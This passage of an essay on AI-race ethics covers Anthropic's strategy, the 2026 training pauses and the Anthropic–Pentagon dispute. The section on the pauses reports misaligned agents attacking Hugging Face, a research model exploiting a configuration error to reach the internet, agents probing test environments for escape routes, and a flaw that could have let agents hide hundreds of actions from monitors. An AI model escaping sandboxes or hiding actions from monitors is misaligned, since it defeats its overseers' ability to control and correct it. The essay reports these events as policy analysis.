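The company does more harm than good if it raises its rivals' risk above 35%. Because a rival wins three times out of four, a one-point change in the rivals' risk matters three times as much as a one-point change in the company's own. Amodei is therefore right to emphasise his company's influence on others, but the same reasoning means any acceleration does more harm.

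Anthropic has sometimes held back. Amodei says that in the summer of 2022 he decided not to release a powerful model because he worried about the risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the public race began without Anthropic. This supports his view that one company's restraint can't prevent a race, though a delay of even a few months might be valuable just before advanced AI arrives.

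Amodei gives a later example in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Selected partners used them for cyberdefence in the meantime. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. The delay made the release safer, but it didn't necessarily slow the development of the next model.

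Much of what Anthropic does pushes the frontier forward. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) studies the prospectus for the company's public share sale and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. On his reading, the business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

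These figures overstate the acceleration, because some of the same chips, engineers and investment would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. But some of the investment wouldn't have gone into AI, and a strong competitor gives the others a reason to spend more. Nobody has measured the net effect.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic starts two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. He thinks the safety race doesn't justify the other, because even the industry's best practices are far from adequate. He also thinks a company can influence its rivals from second place, or from a tie for first. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Yet one of Calvin's complaints is about Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts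 that this comment and two other items on Calvin's list could have been handled better.

Second place is better than first for a safety-focused company if it gives the company most of the same influence while accelerating AI much less. Keeping most of the influence seems plausible for published safety methods, which rivals can copy from anyone. It is less plausible for recruiting, because many talented people want to work on the best models.

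### What Anthropic gains

Being at the frontier is also good business, so Anthropic's leaders would have a reason to believe the argument for racing even if it were wrong. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. On November 19, Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (DMNews, 2026).

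Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's valuation when it made its pause pledge, around $4 billion, with its valuation when it removed the pledge, $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. The same sequence would appear if Anthropic had dropped the pledge purely because its competitors were moving faster.

The founders have kept some protection from investors. Public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times, so they can't force it to release a model early. But this also leaves much to the judgement of seven people. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei had cited as a check on the company.

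Amodei can fairly cite choices that cost Anthropic money as evidence that the company cares about more than profit. It refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, and its safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that they annoy the biologists it wants as customers. Anthropic's decision to stay at the frontier isn't evidence either way, because a company that cared only about profit would make the same decision.

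Anthropic's influence on lawmakers raises the same doubt. Amodei helped to pass SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and in June 2026 called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But in the autumn someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted for a few congressional offices. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model.

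Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and promised to clarify the states' role. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The company may therefore have changed its position in response to critics, who had learned of the draft only through a leak.

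*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us* (Olson) reports that Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science work, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He still works there, which is consistent with believing that leaving would increase the danger.

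### If careful people stay out

The usual reply to all these objections is that abstaining would leave AI development to others. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Olson quotes a similar argument from Anthropic, that if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe".

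The reply is stronger for a country than for one company. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably still be ahead of China. The frontier would then have been led by two companies with safety grades of C, compared with Anthropic's C+. The difference is small, though both might have scored lower without Anthropic's example.

An organization can do safety work without building frontier models. METR doesn't build them, but its staff now study Anthropic's from the inside. They can do so only because Anthropic lets them, and a less willing company could refuse. If laws guaranteed that access, careful researchers would have less need to build the strongest models themselves.

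Olson calls the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy circular and unfalsifiable. Amodei does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. The old pledge partly answered this by setting out in advance which missing safeguards would make Anthropic pause. Without such a condition, a safety-focused company can justify continuing for as long as it has a less careful competitor.

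## Does a leader slow down once it is ahead?

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to be more cautious if it gains a significant lead over its competitors. Many people who favor racing expect a leading country to do the same. They accept that speed is dangerous, but say that a country can stop to make its AI safe only if it is far enough ahead of its rivals. If they are right, racing now could lower the total risk of catastrophe, and even someone who applies only the survival test might support it.

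### How a lead could buy safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would give democracies a margin of error during an intelligence explosion. People who discuss AI risk on online forums make the same point by saying that a country a year ahead can pause for three months more easily than a country one month ahead. If the rival keeps going at the same speed, the pause leaves the first country nine months ahead and the second two months behind.

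Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2026 for wanting an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It argued that if Chinese developers were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports this reasoning. When every team's capability is public, a leader with twice the lead can take twice the precautions and still be sure of winning, up to total safety. But the leader in the model always uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, whereas a real leader would gain revenue or military strength.

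So the argument depends on how likely the leader is to spend its lead on safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the preferred actor holds back and 15% if it races, but racing gives it a long lead, and spending that lead on safety would cut the risk to 6%. On the survival test, racing is better only if the actor is more than about 56% likely to spend the lead this way. That probability matters less to someone who also cares about the winner's values. With the inputs from the earlier example and *v* at 0.5, the break-even risk is 24%, so racing at a 15% risk would be worth it even if the leader never slowed down.

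### What a leader needs before it can slow down

To slow down without losing its lead, a leader has to know roughly how far ahead it is. A government that thinks its lead is two months when it is really nine won't dare to pause, and one that makes the opposite mistake could lose its lead by pausing. Companies keep their strongest models private, so nobody can see the full gap between them. The companies also know little about one another's precautions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

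The leader also has to be willing to give up some of its lead, and a lead over China doesn't make American companies willing. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even if America were two years ahead of China, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with each other. Anthropic's argument for a national lead therefore depends on a law or an agreement that slows both companies.

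Extra time is useful only if researchers know what to do with it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more about what goes wrong.

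Finally, a leader can slow down only if it did not get ahead by dropping its precautions. In the Armstrong model, a team that gains a point by dropping precautions loses the same point when it restores them, so only a lead that comes from greater skill leaves room for extra safety. Real races are a little different, because a developer could save time early and use it better later if safety research on later models is worth much more, as Amodei's comparison implies. But it would need to keep the people who know how to do that research. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

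### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for pacing, by which he means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training or technical progress. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

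His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic now does, to check that it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
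3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

As part of the global talks, Singh reports, Amodei suggested a possible "speed limit" on how fast AI may improve itself.

Amodei set the condition that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He therefore combined pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

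This condition is hard to meet while taking as much time as he wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, but Epoch AI puts the average American lead at only seven months. If America slowed down by a year and China didn't, China would move ahead. The plan can work if the lead grows, China agrees to slow down, or Chinese developers slow down because they have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects the last effect to be large enough that America could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

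Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would reject that too, then China isn't his only reason for continuing, and a larger American lead wouldn't persuade him to support a pause.

### How the others replied

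Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. All three endorsed the general idea, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the whole plan.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto thought that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead, but concluded that one wouldn't happen because the governments were against it. The argument for a lead predicts that a country will slow down once it is ahead, but Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because America might lose its lead.

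Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* in the Chinese edition of the Ukrainian news site UA.News. Nvidia sells the chips for new models, so it would probably lose orders in a slowdown.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026, before and after Amodei's essay. The table shows the three pauses with the best public record.

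| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and preparations for its next releases |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

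OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* reports that the company didn't answer questions about when the two-week pause had begun.

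刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. By early September OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical hacking risk. The changes to how OpenAI works may last longer than the pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

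Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic insisted that its precautions were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of August, though, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its test environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a review from earlier in the year, which had found a weakness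 that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

Anthropic's delay in November is different because, Amodei says, no incident prompted it. He wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment before training began. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on security by January, the company will extend the delay.

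*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos models didn't necessarily slow work on the next ones, and the wait addresses that weakness. But two weeks is short and safety research is exempt, so much depends on how Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

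### Did the pauses cost much?

Nobody has measured whether rivals gained from these pauses. If two companies are three months apart, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of the gap and a six-week delay nearly half. The real loss is probably smaller, because some research continued in both cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, but it must have built that model earlier.

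OpenAI paused in September despite strong reasons not to. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came at a "real competitive cost". The company was already under commercial pressure by August. 刘 cites reports that its revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster.

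Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced its delay, according to UA.News, though the company also joined a major stock index that day, which forces some funds to buy. Restraint may hurt companies less than they fear, or investors may have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

It is also hard to know how much work stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day training begins. The article accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic still released new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Some commenters on OpenAI's August pause suspected that a company could also blame safety when a training run had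 gone badly. Evaluators with employee-level access could check such claims, which is a good reason to put Amodei's first step before the others.

These cases are some evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down with rivals only months behind, so a company doesn't need a long lead to pause for a few weeks. But OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, when carrying on unchanged would have risked another public attack. They show that a company will stop to fix an obvious failure, but not that it would stop for a year because researchers suspected that a much stronger model might secretly be misaligned.

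### Who would slow a whole country down?

On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers could pass each level only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what their models do. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this score differently, which makes comparison difficult. According to UA.News, OpenAI doesn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

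Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding. For an initial period, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait considerably. A law would also avoid the risk that competitors who agreed to slow down together might break the rules against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

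Such a law would reduce the national lead. If each wait delayed the next model by a full 90 days and China didn't slow down, two waits would use up about six months of a seven-month lead. That is the worst case, since other research would continue and Chinese developers would have less to learn from. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift, but Congress hasn't passed such a law.

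So far, companies with short leads have paused briefly, but the US government has declined to slow down and has instead acted to extend its lead, most recently with the November chip rule. Supporters of racing can reply that a seven-month lead isn't enough, and that the United States would be more careful with the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. That is untested, but Trump's objection that guardrails would endanger the lead would apply equally to a two-year lead, and a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything may never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

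## Does winning the race give anyone the right to decide?

Unlike Amodei, Trump was elected, but only by Americans, and neither man has asked most people in the world whether they want to run the risks of a race. The legitimacy test is whether those people could accept the winner's control as rightful.

A racing country or company may expose people to a risk of catastrophe they never agreed to. If it wins, it may decide their future for them. It may also win by secrecy, sabotage or force. A race can have any one of these faults without the others. For example, a government might openly risk everyone's lives, win, and hand control to an international body.

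### Imposing risk without consent

Consent can't be necessary for every risk. Drivers put pedestrians in slight danger, and nobody could drive if they had to ask each pedestrian first. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered allowing people to impose risks on others as long as they compensated anyone they harmed. That rule is workable for car accidents, but there would be nobody to compensate after human extinction.

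Sven Ove Hansson offers a different rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this standard, because pedestrians also benefit from roads and most people impose similar risks on one another. An AI race meets it less well, because a farmer in Peru can't impose a comparable risk on people in California, and no racing country has made a binding promise to share the benefits with him.

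In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tests a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and he compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Johann Frick applies this approach to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Vaccinating a million children can be justified even if the vaccine will kill one of them, because it improves every child's chances.

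Racing can make some people better off in expectation and others worse off. Suppose it raises the preferred actor's chance of winning from 60% to 90% and the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. For someone who would live half as well under the rival (*v* = 0.5), racing raises the expected value from 0.72 to about 0.81. For a bystander with *v* = 0.95, it lowers the expected value from about 0.88 to 0.85. If 30% of humanity were in the first group and 70% were bystanders, the average would rise very slightly, so an expected-value calculation would favor racing even though most people would be worse off in expectation.

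Scanlon's approach doesn't automatically favor the bystanders, though. Each of them loses about 0.04 if the country races, while each person who fears the rival loses about 0.09 if it doesn't, so the strongest single complaint is against holding back. The bystanders can reply that by racing, the country would itself endanger them, whereas by holding back it would only fail to protect others from its rival. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but this is disputed.

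The racing country might also say that the rival would create the danger anyway. That is a good defence if racing reduces the total risk, since nobody needs permission to make the world safer. If racing adds risk, the country is responsible for the added risk, and perhaps for more, because part of the 10% risk from holding back comes from its own slower project, and nobody agreed to that risk either.

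### A cost or a limit?

We can include legitimacy in the decision in two ways. One is to treat it as part of how good the outcome is, so that an illegitimate win is worth less than a legitimate one but a large enough gain can make up for the difference. The other is to treat it as a limit on what anyone may do, whatever the gain.

In the same race, a win by the preferred actor might lose some share of its value if the actor raced without permission. The table shows how large that share can be before holding back becomes the better choice.

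| Value of a rival's win (*v*) | Largest loss of value at which racing is still better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | None, because racing is already worse |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0 | 29% |
| −0.5 | 47% |

Someone who puts *v* at 0.5 should still race if they think illegitimacy reduces a win's value by a tenth, but should hold back if they think it reduces it by a fifth. These figures are based on the generous assumption that a win without racing is fully legitimate.

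If legitimacy is a limit, the table is irrelevant, and the country may not race without some acceptable form of authorization even if *v* is −0.5. Nozick called such limits "side constraints" and distinguished them from goals. A country whose goal is to minimize violations of consent might race to stop a rival from committing more of them. But a side constraint applies to each actor's own conduct, so a country has to respect it even if a less principled rival then wins.

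That is a lot to ask, and Nozick left open whether constraints still apply when breaking them is the only way to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Supporters of racing will say that permanent totalitarian rule would be such a horror, but so would extinction, which racing can make more likely. Anyone who allows this exception therefore has to estimate the probabilities again, although they can demand a much larger gain before racing than the break-even calculation requires.

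### Elected governments and everyone else

An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company or an autocracy, because the people it governs can remove it. A chief executive answers mainly to a board and shareholders, and Xi Jinping doesn't face competitive elections. But a coup inside the winning country would end its voters' claim too.

Winning an election doesn't give a government a mandate on every question. Americans have never voted on whether to build superintelligence, and Congress hasn't passed a law authorizing a race to it. A government that wanted a stronger mandate could ask voters or Congress for one.

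A government's claim to decide is also much weaker over people in other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% can't vote in its elections. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say, then nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. We can reject that as impractical and still think foreigners have a right not to be put in serious danger.

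Nuclear testing is a useful precedent. France was a democracy when it tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific, but the fallout reached people who could not vote there. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while it considered the case. France rejected the court's authority and kept testing, then announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground. The case shows that other countries can object to risks an elected government imposes on them, but that a court can do little when a nuclear power ignores it.

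The stakes are much larger with advanced AI because, as Kumari argues in *AI slow down* (2026), the countries that control the best models and chips will probably have the most influence over the rules for everyone.

### For all of humanity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One of his reasons is fairness, since everyone bears the risk and so should get a share of the benefits. He suggested that a company could follow the principle and still make a profit by promising in advance to distribute any profits above some very large amount, such as a trillion dollars a year, to everyone in the world.

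The principle covers who should benefit from superintelligence, but not who should make the decisions. A dictator who cured every disease and shared the wealth equally might satisfy it without asking anyone's opinion. OpenAI's Charter has the same gap, since it says the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Ordinarily, people can sue or replace a trustee who betrays them, but humanity has no way to do this to OpenAI.

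Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would give more countries a role. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and that the coalition could gradually admit countries that aren't natural allies but meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Members would share chips, medical advances and defences against AI attacks.

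This is a better answer to the 96% than a purely American win, but the consent would be imperfect. Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside, partly by denying chips to those who do. A poor country might join because refusing would hurt it too much. Members also wouldn't get a vote on whether anyone should build powerful AI at all.

### Waiting for everyone

The obvious objection is that nobody can get the consent of eight billion people. If careful countries wait for it, countries that don't care about consent will go ahead and decide for everybody.

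This is a strong argument against requiring unanimity, but there are many options between unanimity and no consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. An agreement on superintelligence that included the United States, China and many other countries would be far more legitimate than a decision by one country, even if some refused to sign.

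The objection also doesn't show that the winner has a right to rule. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel without asking the others, but that doesn't entitle the passenger to choose the destination or keep driving once another driver arrives. A country that raced only because it had no time to get consent should start asking for it as soon as it has won. If the country has no plan for giving up control, we should doubt that the emergency was its real reason for racing.

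### Secrecy, sabotage and force

Some secrecy is compatible with consent. A company can hide its model's weights and training methods while telling the public how dangerous the model might be. But people can't agree to a risk they don't know exists. The Manhattan Project was much more secret. Even Harry Truman, the elected vice president, didn't learn its details until he became president.

Sabotage and force are harder to excuse, but their purpose matters. If a rival is about to run a large risk of killing everyone, a country that disables its data centre could be acting in defence of the whole world. If the country then builds the same system itself, it has much less of an excuse, because it has shown that it objected to the rival winning rather than to the risk. The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to deter everyone from building superintelligence is therefore easier to defend than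 sabotage by a country trying to finish first.

A state that begins illegitimately can become legitimate over time. Conquest created many of today's states, and later generations came to accept them. But that acceptance is evidence of legitimacy only if people were able to object. A winner that could use AI to monitor and persuade everyone might become popular without becoming legitimate.

### Have people agreed to a race?

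*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of American adults. Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

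A different survey found more support for competition. YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News on September 16–18, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. But people also generally wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely.

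These views are consistent if China also slows down, or if America's lead is large enough to give some up. Politicians on both sides can still use them to claim public support. Neither set of findings measures how much extra risk of catastrophe Americans would accept for a better chance of beating China, though a race would require them to accept such a risk. The polls also surveyed only Americans.

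The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organized by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It therefore treats legitimacy as a requirement in addition to safety. The signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement doesn't define strong buy-in or say which countries' publics count, so two governments could each claim to have it.

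Along with the statement, the institute published a survey of about 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for the ban, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but its results point the same way as AP-NORC's.

*Pacing the Frontier* is a 2026 letter from employees, who know more than the public about what companies are building. They are therefore well placed to warn everyone else, and they can also refuse to do the work. But people who sign open letters are a self-selected group, and their support for a race or opposition to one could not stand in for the public's.

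### A company's limits and a government's authority

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about who may decide, as well as whether limits on military AI would last. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled in Anthropic's favor in August. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

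On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The ban that followed covered every federal agency as well as military contractors. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces.

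Hegseth's principle is right, but it is less clear that Anthropic violated it. A company exercises authority over a buyer when it sells a weapon and then supervises its use, but not when it refuses to sell. Anthropic's limits were only terms in a contract, and the court found that the company couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. But a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, the company wanted a say in some urgent decisions, which is much closer to a veto.

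The company's two limits also need different defences. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's models aren't reliable enough. That is a manufacturer's judgement about its own product, and better models could change it. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance on the grounds that it violates Americans' fundamental rights. It has no special expertise on that question, and in a democracy legislatures and courts should normally settle it. Until they do, the company can refuse to take part, as any citizen might.

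The government's authority had limits too. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but the California court held that it could not punish a critic. The court also doubted that the government really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally declared the company a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here".

The appeals court sided with the Pentagon 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivering it, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory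 supply updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two rulings so far dealt with retaliation and the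 government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither decided what limits a democracy should put on military AI.

People outside America had even less say in the dispute. A reader of Amodei's statement pointed out that Anthropic's objection covers only the surveillance of Americans, and Amodei says he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Governments routinely spy abroad, and a company that refused to help with any of it might lose all its defence work. But American law protects foreigners abroad far less than it protects Americans, so allowing "all lawful uses" leaves them exposed, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance wouldn't have protected them either.
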